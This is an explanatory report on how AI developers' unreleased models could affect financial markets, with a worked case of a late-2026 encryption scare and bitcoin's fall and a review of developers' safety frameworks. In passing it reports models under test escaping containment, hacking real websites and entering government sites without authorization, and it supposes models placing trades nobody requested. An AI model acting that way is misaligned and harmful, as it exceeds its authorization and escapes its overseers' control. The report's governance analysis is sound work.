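# Financial-market risks from AI developers' unreleased models

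## What unreleased models are and how they can affect markets

An unreleased model is a trained or partly trained AI model that the public cannot use. Its developer may still be testing it, using it in-house, or letting a few chosen outsiders use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, both have unreleased models that are stronger than any they sell. Such models matter to financial markets for two reasons. A model may be able to do something that banks and exchanges have not prepared for, such as breaking into computer networks. Traders can also profit from knowing, or guessing correctly, what a model can do.

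### The stages of release

Training, in which a model learns from data, takes weeks or months of computation, and developers start testing partial versions before it ends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three phases, each with its own safeguards. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. During internal deployment, when OpenAI uses the model for its own work, it tests the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intended) and monitors its behavior. During external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

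Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. The first definition is more useful for questions about markets, because the risk arises when insiders know something that outsiders don't. Internal deployment can also spread that knowledge from a research team to much of the workforce. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before deploying its Claude Mythos Preview model widely inside the company.

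The next stage is often limited release, in which only selected outsiders get access. Anthropic's draft plan for Mythos, which The Decoder described after a leak, was to start with a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity, then widen access gradually. In April 2026 the company publicly released a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, and conceded that it trailed Mythos, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). By June it had released a newer model in two forms. One, Fable 5, was for general use and had extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic (2026). Public release can therefore be partial, since anyone could use Fable 5 but not its strongest cyber abilities.

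Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An investor would value a delayed model quite differently from a cancelled one, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported a delay, while the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

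### The gap between internal and public models

OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, a precedent that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites. At that time, developers withheld models mostly to finish such work. By August 2025, they also had a commercial motive. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a developer has a reason not to sell a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers, since rivals would be among the buyers. Of the 20 participants in the 2026 paper who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. One of them predicted that companies would hold back the strongest model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it (trained to imitate it).

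Model 2 is a rare case in which the gap has been measured. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August disclosure, compares it with Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had then announced. Model 2 led by 1.5 points on a general capability index, or about a month of progress, and scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the task, and an overall score is a poor guide to, for instance, a model's skill at attacking payment software. The figures describe the position in mid-July, and Anthropic expressed less confidence than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

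*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, is the fullest account of unreleased models in late 2026. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and another proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even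 if doing so hurt the company.

The sources are anonymous and the article contains no measurements, so outsiders can't quantify "far more powerful". But neither company disputed the gap in its reply, as Mills reports it, and there is public evidence for it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. It seems reasonable to treat a large gap as established and its size in any finance-related skill as unknown.

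### What moves a price, and what counts as harm

A share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Suppose that a software firm's share is worth $100 if its main product keeps selling and $60 if AI makes the product obsolete. If investors put the chance of obsolescence at 10%, the share should trade near $96. If they raise that chance to 50% after a report that an unreleased model can do what the product does, the share falls to $80, a drop of about 17%, before the firm has lost any customers. This is called repricing, a change in price that happens because investors have changed their view of an asset's value. A false report can also cause repricing if it is credible enough to change investors' estimates, though the price should recover if someone refutes it.

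Borrowing can make a fall in prices worse. If an investor buys $100 of an asset with $20 of savings and an $80 loan, a 10% fall in the price wipes out half of the savings, and a 20% fall wipes out all of them. To avoid a loss on the loan, the lender or the exchange's software automatically sells the position once losses have used up the collateral, which is the money or assets pledged against the loan. This sale, called a forced liquidation, adds to the selling already under way and can push the price low enough to trigger the next borrower's liquidation. A modest change of opinion can therefore produce a large fall, whose final size depends more on how much traders had borrowed than on the news.

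Falling prices alone do not show that anything has gone wrong with a market. An investor who holds the software firm's share through the drop to $80 suffers an ordinary loss. Nobody cheated, and the price changed to reflect new information. Supervisors generally do not try to prevent such losses.

Market integrity concerns fair trading. If an employee of the AI developer sold the share at $96, knowing what the report would reveal, the buyer lost money to someone with an unfair advantage, which is a harm even if the trade was too small to move the price. Financial stability concerns whether the system keeps working, so that people can withdraw money, payments arrive and exchanges open. The threat to stability is systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some firms or services disrupts the whole financial system. A day-long failure of a payment network could threaten stability even if no asset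 price had moved beforehand, while a trillion-dollar fall in technology shares might leave banks sound. One event can do all three kinds of damage, but an assessment still needs to treat them separately because they have different remedies. For example, trading rules for staff don't protect a bank from a security flaw in its software.

### Four channels

The most direct channel is an attack on financial infrastructure. A model that finds unknown software flaws could help an intruder break into a bank, an exchange or a technology supplier that many of them share. While the model is unreleased, most defenders cannot use it to look for the same flaws. Someone might steal the model, a customer in a limited release might misuse it, or it might get out of its test environment on its own. Incidents like the last have already happened. Mills attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that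 hosts AI models, to unreleased models, and Beaumont reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents entered government websites without authorization. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found only in a later review that there were 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access, including three in which it hacked real websites. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's risk framework. Models under development have therefore already broken into systems without authorization, but a case in which one disrupts a bank, exchange or payment system remains hypothetical.

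Markets can reprice on news or rumor about an unreleased model without any attack, and the news need not come from an official announcement. The public learned of Mythos in March 2026 because Anthropic had misconfigured its content management system and left a draft blog post in a searchable data store, as Fortune (2026) reported. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. In a leak like this, traders see a developer's strongest claims at an unplanned time and without the context that a planned announcement would supply. Markets have already reacted to what unreleased models can do, most visibly when bitcoin fell after news about encryption in December 2026, though it is harder to determine how much of any given fall the news itself explains.

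Insider trading depends on material nonpublic information, which is information that the public does not have and that a reasonable investor would consider important to a trading decision. Anthropic has listed its shares on the stock exchange, so knowledge of an unreleased model may be relevant to the developer's own share price. It may be even more relevant to the share prices of other companies, such as the software firm in the example above, a security vendor or a chipmaker. The people who hold such knowledge include staff, contractors, outside evaluators, limited-release customers and officials who attend briefings. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about debates over internal models, which suggests that this information spreads widely and is not kept fully confidential. People therefore have the opportunity to trade on it, but proving that a particular person did so requires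 trading records, which a newspaper or a model evaluator does not have.

The last channel is trading by the model itself. A developer could set an unreleased model to trade for the company's own profit, using forecasting skill that no other trader can buy. Or a model working on another task, with access to accounts and the internet, could place trades that nobody asked for. Algorithms have traded for decades, but this model would have an ability that only one firm has and that no outsider has examined. Stix and colleagues warn in general terms that companies with highly advanced internal systems could accumulate wealth and power undetected, and trading is one obvious way to do so. Unrequested trading looks less remote than it once did, because OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent in completing tasks and had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Both kinds of trading remain hypothetical.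 The incidents on record involve computer intrusions and shortcuts in testing, not trades.

### Who must act at each stage

Four parties help manage these risks. Developers know about their models first and control access to them. Evaluators are independent organizations, such as the nonprofit METR, that test models or check developers' safeguards. AI safety bodies are government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Financial supervisors are the central banks and regulators that oversee banks, payment systems and trading.

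The first three already work together to some extent. Charnock and colleagues report that METR assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a joint exercise, and that all four gave it access to their strongest in-house models. CAISI evaluates models for national security risks before deployment, and Delaney and Acharya proposed moving those evaluations to earlier stages. They also saw the internal period as a potential "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internally deployed models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They count the difference from public models among the four most important items to disclose. They name California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office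 as the regulators to receive the reports, but neither supervises banks or markets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that existing rules cover internal use only partly.

There is no established procedure for dividing up the work on market risk in particular. The division below is a suggestion, based on who has access to the model and who has the power to respond at each stage.

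| Stage | Who must act | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer, evaluator | Find out whether a new capability threatens financial systems or could reprice assets; record who knows |
| Internal deployment | Developer, AI safety body | Control access and staff trading; check that containment works |
| Limited release | Developer, AI safety body, financial supervisor | Choose recipients who can fix weaknesses; bind them to confidentiality and trading limits |
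| Public release | Developer, financial supervisor | Time the announcement; watch for disorderly trading and attacks |
| Withheld for good | Developer, evaluator, AI safety body | Keep the controls in force; reassess as public models catch up |

The last row matters because a release normally ends the secrecy and most of the insider's advantage. Model 2 has no release date, so an employee who knows what it can do may hold material nonpublic information until a public model matches it or the company discloses the capability.

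## A worked case: the encryption scare and the fall in bitcoin, late 2026

In the first five days of December 2026, bitcoin lost almost a third of its value after US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption. Two of the companies then confirmed that their researchers had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. Nobody has reported a theft that used the weaknesses. The losses came from investors repricing bitcoin, and borrowing made them worse. The record of prices and announcements is detailed enough to test which news the market reacted to.

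The news concerned public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic. Each user has a secret private key and a public key to share, linked by a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In RSA, one widely used method, the calculation multiplies two large prime numbers, and an attacker would have to work out the primes from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve instead. A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines. The main standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

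### From the rumors to the joint statement

Speculation that AI could crack encryption peaked in late November with rumors that models were close to solving P versus NP, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). P versus NP is the 55-year-old question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A practical method for doing this would defeat public-key cryptography, because a guess at a private key is quick to check. AI models had already solved some very complex open problems in mathematics, which may have made the rumors easier to believe. Influencers also claimed that an AI had broken RSA-2048, the common version of RSA that uses a 617-digit number, according to *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026).

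On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography reporting that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the new, post-quantum kind of encryption. Independent cryptographers told reporters that the attack was not practical. Anthropic had shown the results to a panel of outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

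On Wednesday, December 2, the US government issued two statements that differed in tone. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

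Both statements can be true. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once a method of attack has matured, so a weakness can threaten military secrets long before a thief could use it to empty an account. But neither statement named the affected algorithms, so investors had to guess which description applied to their holdings. The warning was also unusual enough to attract attention. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has researched cryptography, called it "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

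The NSA's technical guidance added to the confusion. It listed methods that operators should find and remove, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. A trader who saw bitcoin's type of signature on a list published alongside a warning could easily have thought it was broken or weakened.

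Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's advice on Wednesday. That night Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, wrote on X that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". In a post he later deleted, Prince suggested that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*. Elon Musk also amplified the fears, then tried to calm them. On Thursday, experts told Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But those who knew the details were staying quiet, as Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

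A more specific rumor followed on the afternoon of Friday, December 4. The investor Martin Shkreli, citing unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI had given US intelligence agencies a proof that P equals BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problem a quantum computer can, including those that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on. Dan Roberts, a scientist at OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, denied the rumor that evening, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

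The earlier claims that an AI had broken RSA-2048 seem to be overblown, according to Tangermann, who links to a Financial Times report. That is reassuring for much of online finance, but offers little reassurance to bitcoin's owners. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem from RSA, so a method that fails against RSA might still work against elliptic curves.

In a joint statement on Saturday, December 5, the two companies confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would move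 their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The joint statement also distinguishes between two discoveries that much of the week's commentary had confused. The lattice papers are public and concern the replacement for today's encryption. The undisclosed weaknesses are in cryptography now in use, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice work. A reader who confused the two would have concluded that AI had broken both today's encryption and its replacement, which neither company had claimed. Bitcoin does not use lattice cryptography, so the papers of November 30 posed no direct danger to it, although they are relevant to which signatures it might adopt later.

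### Why bitcoin is exposed

Bitcoin has no bank to check who owns what. A coin belongs to whoever can produce a valid digital signature to spend it. To create one, the owner's software picks a private key *d*, a random number of up to 78 digits, and computes the public key *Q*:

*Q = dG*

Here *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve called secp256k1, and *dG* means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's rule of addition. A phone can compute *Q* from *d* in a fraction of a second. Recovering *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best publicly known methods, far more than all the world's computers could perform. A signature proves that the signer knows *d* without revealing it. Anyone who found a faster way to recover *d* could sign as the owner, and the network would accept the theft as an ordinary payment, which nobody could reverse.

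An attacker first needs to see the public key, *Q*. Many bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the key, which does not reveal the key. The key becomes visible when the owner first spends from the address, so any coins left there are exposed. Coins from bitcoin's earliest years were exposed from the start because the software then recorded public keys directly. Coins whose keys are still hidden would be safer, but a fast enough attacker could steal them in the minutes between the announcement of a payment and its confirmation.

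Geoff Kendrick, head of digital-asset research at the bank Standard Chartered, estimates that about 2 million bitcoins sit in self-custody wallets with exposed public keys, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). Some may belong to bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. These coins make up about a tenth of the bitcoins in existence and were worth almost $120 billion at the December 1 price. A thief who sold even some of them would also lower the value of everyone else's coins.

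A bank can replace a weak algorithm on its own systems, but Bitcoin's users have to agree on new rules, and then each owner has to move their coins to a new kind of address. Owners who have lost their private keys cannot do this. The network's last upgrade took three years, according to Inquisitr. IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Hits Two-Year Low* (2026) likewise treats the exposed keys and the difficulty of coordinating an upgrade as the central problem. By contrast, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency, plans to have protection in place in 2027 or 2028.

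For these reasons, Standard Chartered cut its bitcoin forecasts on December 4 from $100,000 to $60,000 for the end of 2026, from $200,000 to $100,000 for 2027, and from $500,000 to $250,000 for 2030, according to 中财网's *渣打因AI量子计算风险 大幅下调比特币长期预测* (2026). The bank still expected digital assets to rise over the medium term and considered the problem solvable. Its reduced forecast for 2026 was still above that day's market price, so it was predicting a slower rise.

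Several people with large interests in cryptocurrency argued that the market had misread the danger. Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of the exchange Gemini, pointed out that bitcoin does not use P-256, the curve people were worried about. That would matter a great deal if the weakness were specific to P-256. But both curves rely on the difficulty of recovering *d* from *Q*, and a better general method for doing so could affect both. The companies have not said whether their findings concern elliptic curves at all, so the argument shows only that bitcoin might be safe.

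### The market figures

Bitcoin trades around the clock on many exchanges, so reports of its price differ with the hour and the source. The table gives the figures that are most consistent with each other. The price for November 4 is an estimate based on Inquisitr's report that Saturday's low was about half of it.

| Date (2026) | Bitcoin price | News |
|---|---|---|
| November 4 | About $82,000 | None from this episode |
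| December 1 | About $59,600 at the close | Lattice papers out the day before |
| December 2 | $58,868 at the close | Two US government statements; companies endorse them |
| December 3 | $50,926 at the low | Prince's posts the night before |
| December 4, midday in New York | About $51,000 | Standard Chartered's cuts; Shkreli's rumor follows |
| December 5, early | $40,907 at the low | OpenAI's denials the evening before |
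| December 5, after the joint statement | $43,300, then $44,700, then $43,200 | Companies confirm the weaknesses |
| December 7 | About $46,500 | No algorithm named |

News outlets gave different figures for Thursday's fall because they measured it at different hours. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) gave 11.8% late in the New York trading day. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) gave 13% in the early morning, and BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) gave almost 14%. Bitcoin fell 13.5% from Wednesday's close to Thursday's low.

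凤凰网 relayed a figure of about $41,400 for Saturday's low. The data firm Coin Metrics put it at $40,906.74, a figure that also appears in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). EconoTimes called the week bitcoin's worst in more than six years, while Inquisitr called the fall the steepest seven-day drop since at least June 2022. Inquisitr's description is more cautious and is compatible with EconoTimes' claim.

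Sabin puts the fall in the market value of all cryptocurrencies at about $200 billion in 24 hours early in the episode, and IBTimes UK's *Crypto Bloodbath Sees $203B Wiped Out in 24 Hours* (2026), dated December 7, gives more than $203 billion. The figure fits Thursday, December 3, when bitcoin fell by about $7,900. Multiplied by 20 million coins, that comes to almost $160 billion, and the declines in ether and other coins could account for the rest. Market value is calculated by applying the latest price to every coin, but most holders did not sell at that price.

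The joint statement lifted bitcoin only briefly. The price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 within three minutes, a gain of 3%, and was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Most of the recovery from the morning's low had happened before the companies published anything, so some accounts overstate the statement's effect by measuring from that low. The reversal is understandable, because the companies had confirmed that the weaknesses were real and had given bitcoin's owners no assurance about elliptic curves.

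### How borrowing deepened the fall

Many cryptocurrency traders borrow to make larger bets. A trader with $1,000 could borrow $9,000 and buy $10,000 of bitcoin at Wednesday's closing price of $58,868. This is called "ten times leverage" because the position is ten times the trader's own money. Each 1% fall in the price costs the trader $100, or 10% of the original $1,000, and a 10% fall loses all of it.

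In practice the exchange liquidates the position slightly earlier. Suppose it sells once the trader's remaining stake is only 1% of the position's value (the exact threshold varies). If the position is then worth *V*, the remaining stake is *V* − 9,000, and the sale happens when

*V* − 9,000 = 0.01*V*

This gives *V* = $9,091, a fall of 9.1%, which corresponds to a bitcoin price of about $53,500. The price was already well below that by 7:13 a.m. in New York on Thursday. The trader would have lost more than $900 of the $1,000 and, with the position closed, would have gained nothing from a later recovery. Someone who had bought $1,000 of bitcoin without borrowing would have been down about $91 at $53,500.

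Positions with less leverage are liquidated at lower prices. Under the same assumptions, a position with five times leverage is liquidated at about $47,600 and one with three times leverage at about $39,600. Thursday's fall would therefore have liquidated the positions with ten times leverage, and Saturday's fall those with five times. Each round of forced selling would have helped push the price toward the level at which the next group would be liquidated.

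The reported totals fit this pattern. Exchanges liquidated more than $2 billion of cryptocurrency positions in the 24 hours around Thursday's fall. 凤凰网, citing the data firm CoinGlass, reported that the 24-hour total had reached $4.48 billion by Saturday, of which $3.66 billion, or 82%, was in long positions (bets on a rising price). The other $820 million was in short positions (bets on a falling price), which exchanges close by buying when the price jumps. These totals count the full size of the positions. If all the long positions had used ten times leverage, traders would have put up about $366 million of their own money for them.

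Liquidations totaled $4.48 billion, about 2% of the $200 billion loss, but they may have caused a larger share of the fall. The price depends on the small fraction of coins that change hands at any moment, so a few billion dollars of urgent selling can move it a long way when buyers are scarce. Measuring the effect properly would require minute-by-minute trading records from the exchanges.

### Shares and gold on the same days

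If investors had been fleeing risk in general on Thursday, shares should have fallen too. Causa Markets recorded these prices fifteen minutes before the New York stock market closed:

| Asset | Close, December 2 | 20:45 GMT, December 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $58,868 | $51,912 | −11.8% |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | 7,401 | 7,399 | 0.0% |
| Nasdaq Composite (technology-heavy) | 24,689 | 24,754 | +0.3% |
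| Chip company shares | 9,627 | 9,957 | +3.4% |
| Gold | $3,680 | $3,775 | +2.6% |

Thursday's fall was therefore specific to cryptocurrency. Cybersecurity shares rose sharply during the week, as Caputo and colleagues report, presumably because investors expected companies to spend more on protection. Ether fell about 11% on Thursday although its developers have a plan for new signatures, and over the week an index of 20 cryptocurrencies fell about 22% against bitcoin's 25%. These falls are hard to reconcile with Causa Markets' argument that the market was pricing a risk specific to bitcoin, which has no agreed plan for new signatures. Either investors were worried about elliptic-curve signatures in general, or traders who needed cash sold whatever they held.

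Friday's decline is harder to interpret because stocks fell too. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, lost 2.6%, according to closing prices published with Daodu's *Standard Chartered Halved Its Bitcoin Price Target* (2026). This wider fall probably explains some of bitcoin's decline that day. But even if bitcoin typically moved twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, an assumption chosen only for illustration, that would explain only about 5 percentage points of the 20% drop between Friday midday and Saturday's low. Stock markets were closed for the last part of that drop, so bitcoin can't be compared with stocks for those hours.

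### What caused the fall

Bitcoin was already falling before the government said anything. Sabin reports a fall of more than 40% since September 4, but the price was still about $82,000 on November 4, so most of the fall came after that date. By the close on December 1, bitcoin had dropped 27% from its early-November level, more than half of the dollar decline to the December 5 low. A headline such as "bitcoin halves on AI encryption fears" therefore attributes a large earlier loss to the December news.

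Bitcoin also faced other pressures in November. Investors withdrew a record $6.2 billion that month from exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026), which also quotes the commentator Mark Moss on how borrowing and a shortage of buyers contributed. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates on December 9, which would make bitcoin less attractive because it pays no interest. The encryption rumors of late November may have contributed to the fall, but the evidence does not separate their effect from that of these other pressures. Interest rates are a poor explanation for Thursday's plunge, since the yield on ten-year US government bonds did not change that day.

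The timing also complicates the usual account that the NSA's warning caused the December fall. Sabin (2026) published *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* at 1:37 p.m. New York time on Wednesday, at least two hours before the market data's daily close. At that close, bitcoin was down only 1.2% from Tuesday. The large fall came overnight, after Prince's posts. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed Thursday's selling "in significant part" to fears following the NSA's call, and Prince's posts clearly carried weight because of the warning. But traders seem to have reacted fairly calmly to the official text until Prince, an executive who had been briefed, implied that the truth was worse. Alternatively, the warning may have caused the fall after a delay, because investors in Asia and Europe read it only when their own day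 began. Hourly prices would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The rumor is the most plausible cause of part of bitcoin's drop from about $51,000 on Friday to $40,907 early on Saturday. No new official warning appeared in that interval. Shares in IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave, which build quantum computers, each fell more than 10% after Shkreli's post. This suggests that investors were reacting to the rumor, because a proof that ordinary computers can match quantum ones would destroy the companies' main selling point, whereas a warning to prepare for quantum computers would not. But bitcoin kept falling after OpenAI's denials, so the rumor cannot explain the whole fall. Standard Chartered's cuts, the weak stock market and growing liquidations overlapped with the rumor.

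Borrowing explains the depth and speed of the fall better than its start. Causa Markets makes this point about Thursday, and it applies even more to the following two days, when liquidations roughly doubled. By December 7, bitcoin was about 14% above its low, although nobody had named the affected algorithm. This rebound is consistent with forced selling having pushed the price too low, but it could also mean that investors had come to believe the denials.

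The findings had no direct effect on the price that outsiders can detect, because almost nobody trading could see them. Staff and briefed outsiders could have traded on them, but no public evidence shows that anyone did. The findings were a necessary cause of the December fall, because without them there would have been no NSA warning and no briefing for Prince to describe, but they did not determine its size. If a successful attack would make bitcoin worthless, a 31% fall corresponds to investors raising the chance of one from zero to 31%, which is a large change to base on two statements and some posts. Whether investors overreacted depends on whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which the companies and the government have kept secret.

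## Assessing a model's market risk before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it does when it finds one. None of these frameworks lists harm to financial markets. A team whose model found a weakness in encryption would have reason to consider cyberattacks, but the frameworks would not require it to consider how news of the discovery might affect the price of bitcoin.

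### What developers test for now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for models that automate research. It sets none for cyber ability, although Anthropic tests for it and has restricted its Mythos models because of it. The policy covers "catastrophic" risks and gives "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as an example, which might include a collapse of the payment system but would not include a fall in the price of one asset. The listed threats are a minimum, so Anthropic could add a financial one to its reports without rewriting the policy.

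OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is unclear whether a fall in market value, such as the $200 billion that cryptocurrencies lost in a day in December 2026, counts as economic damage. OpenAI also tracks a threat only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticizes the requirement that a threat meet every condition. A sell-off after a rumor would probably not meet them all, because it is hard to measure in advance and prices can recover.

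In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. It has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It uses "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act's sense of large-scale harm from the most capable models, not specifically harm to banks. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

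Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. The manipulation threshold could apply to a model that persuades depositors to withdraw their money, since it concerns changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. But Google calls that threshold exploratory and gives no financial example. In April, Google added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons and misalignment but not cyberattacks, so a model that could stop a single exchange for a day might not reach any threshold.

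Google also gives less attention to the period when a model is used only internally, though staff then learn things that investors would pay to know. It carries out its full assessment before a model's first external release, and may skip the assessment if the release is limited to a small group of trusted testers. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external use.

The documents that come with particular models follow the same categories. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found, covers biology, AI research, alignment and cyber ability. The named cyber tests include one on the Firefox browser and one on open-source programs, and none appears to be specific to payment or trading software. The section-by-section commentary on the November card in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows no financial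 category either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has three threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Yet the company advertises skill in finance, promising "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The developers answer that these frameworks were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic writes that it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for further areas of severe risk. This defense is fair for attacks on banks, because a good cyber test would catch much of that danger. It is weaker for repricing, insider trading and trading by the model itself, which a cyber or autonomy test might miss.

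### A reporting scheme that could be extended

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to what a market assessment needs, because it concerns models that only the developer can use. It proposes a single report format designed to satisfy rules in California, New York and the EU. The paper notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks, from February 24, before announcing it on April 7.

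The scheme considers both a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with one. For each, the developer must discuss means (could the model or person do the harm?), motive (are they inclined to?) and opportunity (could they do it despite the controls?). The answers make up a safety case, a structured argument that using the model is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three, so that the argument still holds if one part turns out to be wrong. They expect arguments based on lack of means to weaken first, as models become more capable.

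The scheme covers a model if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. It might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the model invalidates the last safety case, the developer has 14 days to send regulators a new one. Otherwise, the developer reports every three months. The reports should include the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and put details about insiders in a confidential annex.

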